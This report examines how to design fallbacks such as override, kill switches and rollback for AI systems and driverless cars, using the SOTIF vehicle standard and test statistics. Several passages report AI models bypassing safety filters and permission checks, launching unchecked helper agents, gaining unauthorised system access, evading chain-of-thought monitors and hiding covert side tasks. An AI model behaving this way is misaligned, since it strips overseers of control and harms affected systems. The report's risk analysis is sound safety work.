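# Designing for residual failure in AI systems whose developers claim failure is impossible

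## Background: residual risk, safety claims and fallbacks

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a system's makers have applied all their safety measures, including the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. Engineers usually deal with it by adding a fallback, which is anything that limits harm once the main system has failed or met a situation it cannot handle. For example, a lift has brakes that grip the rails if the cable snaps, even though this is very unlikely.

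The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies run driverless cars and sell AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks such as writing code or making payments with little supervision. Some of these products come with a promise that a particular failure cannot happen. Others lack any means of coping with a particular failure, a design that makes sense only if that failure cannot happen. Both the stated promise and the one implied by the design are impossibility claims. If such a claim is false, the people affected have only whatever fallback someone provided despite it.

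### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from road-vehicle standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares their definitions. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in vehicle systems, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, a broken wrist is the harm, and the risk depends on how often people slip and how badly they are hurt. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where society's moral concepts determine what is unreasonable. A car can therefore be safe in this sense and still carry residual risk.

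ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448 (SOTIF), adds hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its specification or performance is insufficient. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, replaces harm with the broader concept of loss, which includes damage to property and the environment. Under UL 4600, a vehicle is safe when its "post-mitigation risk" (residual risk) is acceptable according to the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 gives the safety case's writers some latitude to decide what "safe" means in it.

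In one example, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and steered for the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The company tried to portray the event as a freak accident that could not have been foreseen. Pulling over is a sensible fallback in most breakdowns, but here it added to the injury. Stopping can also do harm, because a vehicle that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can block a fire engine. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that the fire department later raised to 74. A safety case therefore has to include the residual risk of the fallbacks themselves.

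This report distinguishes between the developer, who builds the system, and the deployer, who puts it to use. A hospital that buys a language model to draft patient letters is a deployer, and a company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both. The developer usually makes the safety claim, but the deployer often controls the conditions the claim depends on.

Four fallbacks matter most for AI systems:

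- Override is a means by which a person countermands or takes over from the system while it is running, as a driver does by braking to cancel cruise control.
- Emergency shutdown stops a system or cuts off its ability to act, like the red button at the foot of an escalator. The press calls it a kill switch.
- Egress is a way for a person or an organisation to get out of a system's reach without the system's help, like a fire door that opens with a push during a power cut.
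- Rollback is a return to an earlier model version or an earlier state of the data, as when a writer restores yesterday's copy of a damaged document.

These fallbacks have different requirements. An override needs a person who is present and paying attention, and an emergency shutdown needs somebody who knows where the system is running. Rollback works only if somebody kept the earlier version, and even then it cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent.

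### Four kinds of confident claim

A developer who sounds certain about safety may be claiming that a failure cannot happen, and a single occurrence would make that claim false. Companies can also make this claim implicitly through a product's design. Tesla designed its Cybercab robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over the driving. The design implies that a passenger will never need to, whatever Tesla says about the reliability of its software.

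A more modest claim is that the probability of the failure lies below a stated figure. This claim is false if the true rate is higher, but a single failure does not settle whether it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with those checks disabled. The company found such behaviour in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", a completion being one output of the model. That could still mean almost 100 cases in every million. The figure also covers only what monitoring caught in past use, and the true rate could be higher, since the same document ranks the model among the most capable that Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

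Some claims that a failure is impossible hold only under stated conditions. If the failure occurs while every condition is met, the claim is false. More often in practice, a condition lapses, and the claim remains true but no longer gives any protection. For example, a model with no internet connection cannot break into a distant company's computers. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had let the models reach the internet, and the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The claim about isolated models was still true, but it did not apply to these models because they had internet access.

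Koopman and Widen make a similar point about cars. Safety arguments often cover only the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is specified to work, and rely on a human to keep the system within it, as a pilot keeps an aircraft out of extreme weather. A car without a driver has to detect when it has left those conditions, and it needs an acceptably safe response when sudden rain or an unforeseen event pushes it out of them. A safety claim limited to the operational design domain does not cover that response.

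The remaining claim is that the failure may happen but people can always stop the system. It is false if even one attempt to stop the system fails, or succeeds only after the harm is done. This is still an impossibility claim, now about the emergency shutdown instead of the main system, though admitting that the system may fail makes it sound cautious. How plausible it is depends on where the system runs. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Doing the same worldwide, he says, is "an almost impossible thing to do".

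### What developers and officials have said

The frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rarely claim in their safety documents that failure is impossible. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Two months later the company judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. In August it raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating was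 still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic rates the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 highly, but still wrote that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

These hedges are honest, but a word such as "low" gives no figure, so nobody can show it to be wrong by counting failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on similar phrases, describing unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report lists limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed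 the transcripts of a separate incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during British government testing. Outside scrutiny was also limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument from the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

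Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a highly capable model once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", even if some risk remains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports results from tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It therefore failed to refuse roughly one request in twelve, leaving the other layers of protection to catch those requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that models of this class "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions". These monitors read a model's chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning it produces before it acts. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors.

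Published figures can still overstate how well a safeguard works. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that Anthropic's monitoring for Opus 4.6 caught 50% of malicious behaviour. The underlying test ran the monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 attacks in every run and caught 8 in every run, so it must have caught the other 12 in between one and nine runs. The 50% appears to count an attack as caught if any run caught it. The average chance of catching an attack in a single run was between 23% and 47%.

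Absolute wording is easier to find in the marketing of products that control AI agents. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business systems, sells a product named Agent Kill Switch. "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it," MuleSoft wrote in its announcement. MuleSoft also offered a spending budget "that can't be overrun" and described every intervention as "Always reversible", with the agent returning to the exact state it was in before the freeze. Restoring the agent would not reverse a payment it had already made. JumpCloud, another vendor, explains in general terms in *What is an Agentic Kill Switch?* that a kill switch ends an agent's sessions, cancels its credentials and "completely neutralizes the unauthorized activity".

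MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the instructions for its product, describes something narrower. Detection and containment work only on gateways that the customer manages. To be able to block an agent at a model proxy, the checkpoint through which agents reach a language model, the customer must apply the kill-switch policy to that proxy. The policy matches the agent's identifier character for character. Nothing goes into quarantine until a person has reviewed the warning, and if the customer sets no detection rules, the detection policy lets every request through. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they make "the kill order holds" a claim that depends on conditions, most of which the deployer has to maintain. Okta, which sells a comparable control, says that its kill switch is manual and that no anomaly will trigger it. To stop an agent from obtaining new credentials,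 administrators have to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server.

Among public officials, President Trump has come closest to saying that people can always stop AI, though he does not speak for a developer. Axios quoted him as saying that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." The same article reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single red button exists, and that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

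Trump's other statements are inconsistent. Asked in April 2026 whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be", according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). He floated further controls after an OpenAI model went rogue, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Salina Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026). The same article quoted Vice President Vance, who acknowledged that any technology has risks but did not think Americans "should be scared of anything". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had earlier complained of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump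 administration's AI doomer moment*. In these remarks, Vance and Sacks play down the danger but do not say that failure is impossible.

Bill Gates made a more limited claim when he dismissed the debate about kill switches and said he wanted mandatory monitoring instead. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems are "not yet at the point" where they seize computers on their own and "can't be shut down". This claim covers only present systems and could become false with the next model. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of one of several proposed shutdown laws, says powerful systems can already "resist human intervention".

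A deployer who must choose a system today cannot wait for this disagreement to end, and can seldom check a developer's claim independently. A hedged claim may be wrong as easily as a boastful one. What should we require of a deployment whose safety claim may be wrong?

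## How the SOTIF standard handles hazards nobody has found

Carmakers have worked on a version of this question for about ten years. A car that steers or brakes by itself will meet situations its engineers never thought of, and the manufacturer has to decide whether to sell it anyway. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), sets out a way to make that decision. A manufacturer that follows it states how much risk is acceptable, searches for dangerous situations without promising to find them all, and argues that the risk from those still undiscovered is low enough.

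### Why a car without faults can still be dangerous

ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. According to the newer ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe, so danger arises only when the car deviates from it. That assumption works for a window motor but not for systems that use cameras, radar and complex software to work out what is happening around the car. Such a system can work exactly as built and still misperceive a scene, react badly to unusual weather, or do something the driver does not expect. ISO considers these causes of danger especially relevant to machine learning.

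The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency." Sometimes the weakness is in the specification. If the engineers left out an uncommon road sign, the car cannot process that sign properly. In other cases the specification is sound but the technology falls short, for instance because a sensor has a limited range. Engineers may or may not know about an insufficiency.

ISO concedes that these weaknesses could count as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different measures. For example, a second identical computer protects against a broken chip, but both computers will misread an unfamiliar sign in the same way. The two standards should therefore be used together. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) reports that earlier research found SOTIF incomplete on its own and recommended combining it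 with the fault-based approach.

Work on the standard began in 2016. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary version, mainly covered driver assistance under human supervision. The full standard, published in June 2022, covers all levels of automation and adds a clause on what the manufacturer must do once customers are using the system. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse, and established functions such as airbags.

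Regulators now rely on the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules accept compliance with it as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles uses the same concepts. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (DGITM, French transport ministry, 2022) quotes the EU regulation's provision that the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art where such information exists.

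### From a road sign to an injury

ISO illustrates its causal chain with automated emergency braking. A car in working order is travelling on a highway when the braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle in front and brakes hard.

The chain starts with a triggering condition, which is whatever led the system to misidentify this sign, perhaps its position on a bend. The condition exposes a functional insufficiency, here the limited accuracy of the system's perception. The resulting hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which creates a hazard such as a collision from behind or a fall inside the vehicle. Harm follows only if the surroundings allow it and nobody regains control in time, so on an empty road the same mistake injures no one outside the car.

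Engineers can intervene at any point in this chain, and where they do so affects how well they deal with unknown causes. Better sign recognition removes one trigger, while a limit on how hard the system may brake reduces the harm from every false alarm, including those whose cause nobody has imagined. For lane keeping, ISO similarly suggests that engineers could compare an unwanted steering intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers can demonstrably control, and limit how strongly the system can steer accordingly.

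Hazardous behaviour can also be an omission. Putze and colleagues describe a car following a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors have only a restricted view of the truck's load, so the car keeps its usual distance when it should drop back.

Putze and colleagues also found that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour". Its diagrams explain the term through triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies, but the definitions of both already depend on hazardous behaviour. They propose defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This removes the circularity but doesn't settle whether half a second of needless braking, for example, is hazardous. ISO allows an acceptance criterion to include physical limits that decide such cases, so the manufacturer has to set those limits before it starts counting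 instances of hazardous behaviour.

### The four scenario areas

A scenario, in the standard's sense, is a sequence of scenes on the road together with the actions and events that connect them. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

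The misread road sign starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 once a test driver reports the needless braking, and to Area 1 once the engineers have improved the software or stopped the system from operating where such signs are present.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of Area 3 represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often they occur and how severe the harm is. Suppose a team finds 1,000 dangerous scenarios, each of which a fleet would meet once in a century, and overlooks one that the fleet meets every week. Area 3 has shrunk by 1,000 scenarios, but if all 1,001 are equally severe, most of the risk remains.

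The goal for Area 3 has changed since the preliminary version of 2019, in which ISO wanted developers to reduce the area as much as possible "with an acceptable level of effort", although the overall aim was already an acceptable residual risk. Under the 2022 standard, as Reichenbächer and colleagues summarise it, developers must reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour until it meets an acceptance criterion. A team that had used up its testing budget could claim to have met the older goal, but it meets the newer one only if the probability is low enough.

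Whether a scenario counts as unknown also depends on who is assessing it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) notes that no objective definition separates known from unknown scenarios, because each manufacturer or testing body may keep its own database. A scenario that one company has recorded may still be in a competitor's Area 3. Area 3 can also grow after release, for example when traffic rules change.

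### The process, clause by clause

The standard's requirements are in Clauses 5 to 13. A manufacturer complies by achieving each clause's objectives and documenting proof that it has done so, and it can largely choose its own methods.

**Specification (Clause 5).** The team describes what the system should do, how it is built and what its limits are. The 2019 version of the standard also lists the warnings and the degradation concept, a plan for how the system reduces its functions when it cannot perform fully. The team revises this description throughout development to reflect later findings.

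Under Clause 6, the team identifies what the system could do wrong and what harm could follow, leaving the causes for later. It drops a behaviour from further analysis if each resulting hazard is generally controllable or harmless. The analysis extends beyond the operational design domain. For the remaining risk, the team sets an acceptance criterion, the level below which that risk counts as reasonable.

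The standard's rationales for this level include reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, requiring the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces, and requiring it to prevent more harm than it causes (a "positive risk balance"). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends assigning a criterion and a test target to every SOTIF hazard, even those that ISO 26262 would leave to ordinary quality management.

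*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example for emergency braking. The system's rate of needless braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. To use invented figures, if a country's drivers travel 500 billion kilometres a year and cause 500,000 such collisions, the system may brake needlessly at most once per million kilometres.

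**Causes (Clause 7).** The team now searches for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind each hazardous behaviour, in the planning software, the sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse by people. One trigger in the 2019 version is an optical illusion of a child running into the road, which some towns paint to make drivers slow down. A camera system may mistake it for a real child. The team then judges whether the system's response to the known triggers is acceptable.

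**Modification (Clause 8).** If the response is not acceptable, the team changes the system. For the painted child, it could add radar or an analysis of how the image moves as the car approaches. It could also restrict the function. For example, a car with a large object sticking out of its open trunk might hit something while parking itself, so the manufacturer can allow automatic parking only with the trunk closed. The team can also hand authority back to the driver or make misuse harder. A restriction rules out a whole class of situations, so it can protect against triggers nobody has found, but only if something enforces it.

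**Test strategy (Clause 9).** The team chooses its test methods and turns each acceptance criterion into a validation target, a result that would show that the system meets the criterion. For road tests, the standard gives a formula for the distance the car must cover without a single hazardous event:

distance = −ln(α) / A

A is the acceptable rate of events, and α is the risk the team will tolerate of passing a system that is too dangerous. The formula assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. With A at one per million kilometres and α at 5%, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without a needless braking event. A car exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of doing so, and a worse car a smaller chance. If an event occurs, the car fails. The team cannot simply extend the drive, because repeated chances would make it easier for a bad system to pass.

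This target is strict because it treats every needless braking event as a collision. The standard therefore lets the team account for the chance that the braking causes harm. If another vehicle is close behind in one out of ten cases, and cannot avoid a collision in one out of five of those, then one event in 50 leads to a crash. The acceptable rate of needless braking rises to one per 20,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to about 60,000 kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues caution that such probabilities may depend on the system itself. For instance, a car that spends more time in dense traffic will more often have another vehicle close behind.

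Under Clause 10, the team tests the sensors, planning software, actuators and complete vehicle in known scenarios, meaning those it has already identified as potentially hazardous. The residual risk from these scenarios must meet the validation targets.

Clause 11 requires the team to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. The team can do this by driving on public roads, testing a fleet over a long period, or varying the details of known scenarios systematically or at random. The 3 million kilometres above would serve this purpose if the routes represent the conditions customers will meet. Driving that distance on dry motorways would provide little evidence about how safe the car is in snow.

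**Release (Clause 12).** The team reviews all the results, argues that the system has achieved SOTIF, and recommends whether to release it.

**Operation (Clause 13).** Before release, the manufacturer must also define a process for monitoring vehicles in use. A new hazard or a change in traffic rules can reopen the risk evaluation. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe recorders that capture the scenarios in which the car made an emergency manoeuvre or the driver unexpectedly took over. These records also show how often the fallback was used.

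### Where fallback enters

The standard's main term for a fallback is "DDT fallback". DDT stands for dynamic driving task, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. In a DDT fallback, the driver or the automated system either takes over this task or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

Who has to respond depends on the level of automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises the car and is the fallback. At Level 3, the user may do something else but must be able to take over within a suitable time. At Levels 4 and 5, the system provides its own fallback. ISO describes the minimal risk condition as the counterpart of the "safe state" in ISO 26262, but its definition requires only that the condition reduce risk. A robotaxi stranded in front of a fire station can meet that definition and still be unsafe,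 because it can block fire engines.

ISO defines the response as following a failure, the detection of a functional insufficiency, or the detection of potentially hazardous behaviour. A hazard that nobody has found usually involves no failure, so the response usually depends on detecting the insufficiency or the behaviour. In the road-sign example, the braking system has no sign of a problem because its data show a vehicle ahead. An attentive driver can see that the road is clear, but a car without a driver needs another source of information to detect the error.

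The 2019 version gives an example. An object detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, but then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. A separate braking system, with its own sensing and processing, still prevents or softens the collision. It only has to detect that something solid is close and getting closer, without identifying the skateboarder or the detector's mistake. How much protection this gives depends on whether the two systems fail in the same conditions.

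People can also weaken a fallback through misuse. ISO adds a note to its definition of misuse: "Misuse can result from overconfidence in the performance of the system." The standard separates misuse that triggers hazardous behaviour, such as switching on a highway function in a city, from misuse that makes the consequences worse. An example of the second kind is a driver who falls asleep while supervising a Level 2 car and so fails to correct a steering error the car made on its own.

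ISO's example of such a car includes a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. For harm to occur, the driver must be inattentive, one triggering condition must defeat the camera, and another must send the car along the wrong path. This combination seems unlikely if the three are independent, but low sun could conceivably dazzle both the driver-monitoring camera and the road-facing camera, and a driver who believes the car cannot leave its lane has less reason to stay alert. Claiming that failure is impossible can therefore raise a system's residual risk. ISO 21448 makes the manufacturer responsible for this effect because the analysis includes foreseeable misuse.

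### Objections and replies

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write specifications complete enough to make the risk reasonable before deployment. They acknowledge that the standard provides for improvements afterwards, but the first release still depends on developers having found enough of the hazards. That may be impossible if the remaining hazards are extremely numerous but individually very rare.

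The SOTIF standard explicitly allows for insufficiencies that are still unknown, and a car can pass Clause 11 with gaps in its specification if they cause harm rarely enough. The doubt about the evidence remains, however, because a manufacturer has to reach its confidence before the cars are in general use. Koopman and Widen find UL 4600 more realistic on this point. Under that standard, a manufacturer can admit substantial uncertainty at launch and must track safety performance indicators, which are field measurements that guide continuous improvement. Field monitoring can prevent a second accident of the same kind, but only a fallback can limit the harm in the first, so the fallback has to be ready on the day of release.

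Their other main objection is that a driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits, but software trained on examples may not detect when conditions differ from its training data. If that data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and so not stop.

The hazard analysis in ISO 21448 covers conditions outside the operational design domain, and activation outside it counts as foreseeable misuse whether or not the car has a mechanism to prevent it. The standard also lists leaving the domain as an occasion for a DDT fallback. Its example, though, is a hazard "which requires a response by the driver", and above Level 3 the car cannot rely on one. The standard makes the system responsible for responding, but the system can do so only as reliably as it can detect that it has crossed a limit.

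Koopman and Widen propose redefining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which acceptable risk is only one. An automated system that halved road deaths overall but doubled the number of pedestrians killed would pass a test of total risk, but many people would still reject it. A constraint can also work without a full analysis of hazards. For example, a rule could require the car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software calculates. Somebody still has to think of the rule, but it covers many scenarios that nobody has listed.

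Birkemeyer and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty, which is that the standard provides no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. To see whether researchers had filled this gap, they reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios, selected from 892 search results. None of the automated approaches covered everything a real road might contain. Missing elements included gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a defective bulb in a traffic light. Methods that search for dangerous scenarios tend to explore only part of the possible range, while methods that cover the range more evenly do not target dangerous scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues conclude that scenarios from existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements, and they recommend combining the techniques.

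The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, and the braking example shows that a developer can estimate risk without counting scenarios. A long enough drive without a hazardous event puts an upper limit on the plausible rate of such events, however many scenarios could cause them. This argument is strong for emergency braking, where the acceptable rate is fairly high and a driver remains in charge, but much weaker for highly automated cars, for which Betschinske and colleagues consider the required test distances infeasible. They examined ten ways to reduce the amount of driving and found that none could fully replace road tests.

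Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, explain why more testing may not show whether a system is safe. They distinguish uncertainty about what safe behaviour is, how the technology will perform, and whether the safety argument is valid. They call the last of these assurance uncertainty. An estimated accident rate cannot include the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. A manufacturer might estimate a very low rate from its tests and still be wrong, because the tests left out a kind of road or because traffic has changed since then.

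Burton and McDermid also point out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the risk from unknown triggering conditions, some of which will inevitably remain in complex systems. Their most important criticism is that the standard addresses robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, but not resilience to unknown triggering conditions. A manufacturer's argument that such conditions will rarely occur or rarely cause hazardous behaviour provides little information about what happens when one does.

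This criticism may be slightly unfair, since the standard defines the DDT fallback and the minimal risk condition, and ISO's skateboarder example shows a second system compensating for an error by the first. But it identifies a real weakness, because a low estimate of unknown risk can make a fallback seem unnecessary even though the estimate is least reliable for the events that would require one.

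Burton and McDermid propose remedies that extend beyond the vehicle. They want manufacturers to design for unknown triggers from the start, and to define risk indicators at deployment that they can predict and then compare with observations. They also describe a British proposal under which a separate regulator would monitor vehicles in use against a target, such as one hazardous event per ten million hours. If one manufacturer missed the target, the regulator would work with it on improvements. If all of them missed it equally, the regulator would conclude that the technical rules needed changing.

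Another option they discuss is a managing system that monitors the main system and intervenes when the risk becomes too high. To be useful, it must detect dangers that the main system misses. A managing system that has to interpret the whole traffic situation would probably miss many of the same dangers. One that checks only a few physical quantities, such as the distance to the nearest object, can go wrong in fewer ways, but it will miss dangers that those quantities do not reveal.

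### Revision and companion standards

A second edition of ISO 21448 is in preparation. Work began on October 14, 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. ISO's entry for the revision, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, lists a working draft under study since July 3, 2026. The scope has not changed so far from the 2022 edition and still excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. The 2022 edition remains in force.

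Companion standards fill some of the gaps. ISO 34502, which covers scenario-based testing, includes an annex on using constrained random tests to identify unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022). This addresses part of Birkemeyer and colleagues' complaint, but the framework applies only to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

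Betschinske and colleagues also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving systems, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. That much testing is feasible, but the distance is based on existing practice instead of an acceptance criterion. A Level 3 car also lacks the constant supervision that catches many errors at Level 2, so with similar test mileage, the fallback must handle more of the risk.

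ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, a committee draft, would extend the approach beyond road vehicles to machines such as excavators, covering systems from operator assistance to full autonomy.

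## What testing and proof can show about unseen failures

Developers often cite clean test results as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how low a limit the results can set on the failure rate. The formula that ISO 21448 gives for calculating this limit from test drives also works for software that runs only in a data centre.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an AI agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

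(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

An agent that completes 100,000 test tasks without a failure could still plausibly fail on 3 tasks in every 100,000, according to a statistical estimate called the rule of three. If customers gave it ten million tasks a day, that rate would produce 300 failures a day.

| Test tasks, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day still possible at ten million tasks a day |
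|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases. As with the test drives, an agent just above the limit has almost a 5% chance of passing, so a developer that tested twenty such agents could expect about one to pass by luck.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, apply the rule to New York's taxis. The city's 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show that a driverless taxi is at least as safe, a company would need to drive about three times that distance, roughly 400 million miles, without a critical crash. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving as much as a cab does, would take 57 years to cover that distance.

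According to RAND, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013. That is one death per 91 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate is no higher would take about 275 million miles without a death.

By late 2025 Waymo's robotaxis had driven roughly 100 million miles without a human driver. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin compared this record to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. The comparison is plausible for injuries, since ordinary traffic produces about 77 reported injuries over that distance, enough to detect a large improvement. It is much weaker for deaths, because ordinary traffic would produce only about one. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, that would be compatible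 with a true death rate nearly three times the usual one.

### Conditions the test has to meet

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system does not change afterwards.

Test tasks are not independent if they are variations on the same templates. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 tasks from 500 templates, and the agent either handles every variation of a template or fails on all of them. The test then contains only 500 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.003% to 0.6%, which would allow 60,000 failures a day.

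A test can also be easier than real use if the testers ask unusually clear questions. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight AI systems that look up legal texts before answering. The systems generally made fewer unsupported claims on questions typical of legal experts than on those typical of civil officers or ordinary citizens. A developer that tested such a product on lawyers and sold it to the public could therefore publish an upper limit on the failure rate that was too low.

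The last assumption fails whenever the developer updates the system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings could invalidate previous experience. Strictly, an update resets n to zero unless the developer can show that it leaves the failure rate unchanged. Koopman adds that the human crash rate used for comparison is hard to determine, and that companies have an incentive to select favourable data.

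Even so, the calculation helps expose exaggerated claims. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread recommends checking whether the evidence would support a claim if nothing ever changed. Evidence that is too thin under those ideal conditions will also be too thin in practice.

### Estimating how much the test has missed

The rule of three gives no idea of how much of the world a test has left out. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. To apply it to an AI agent, take a sample of n tasks from real use, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If that count is f₁, the chance that the next task is of a kind not yet seen is about

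f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one task from the sample at random. If its kind appeared only once, it would be new to somebody who had seen only the remaining tasks. The chance of picking such a task is f₁/n.

If 120 kinds of task appear exactly once among 10,000 tasks, about 1.2% of future tasks will be of kinds missing from the sample. At ten million tasks a day, that is 120,000. Most of them may go well, because a model can often handle new kinds of task. If it failed on one in a hundred, these tasks alone would produce 1,200 failures a day.

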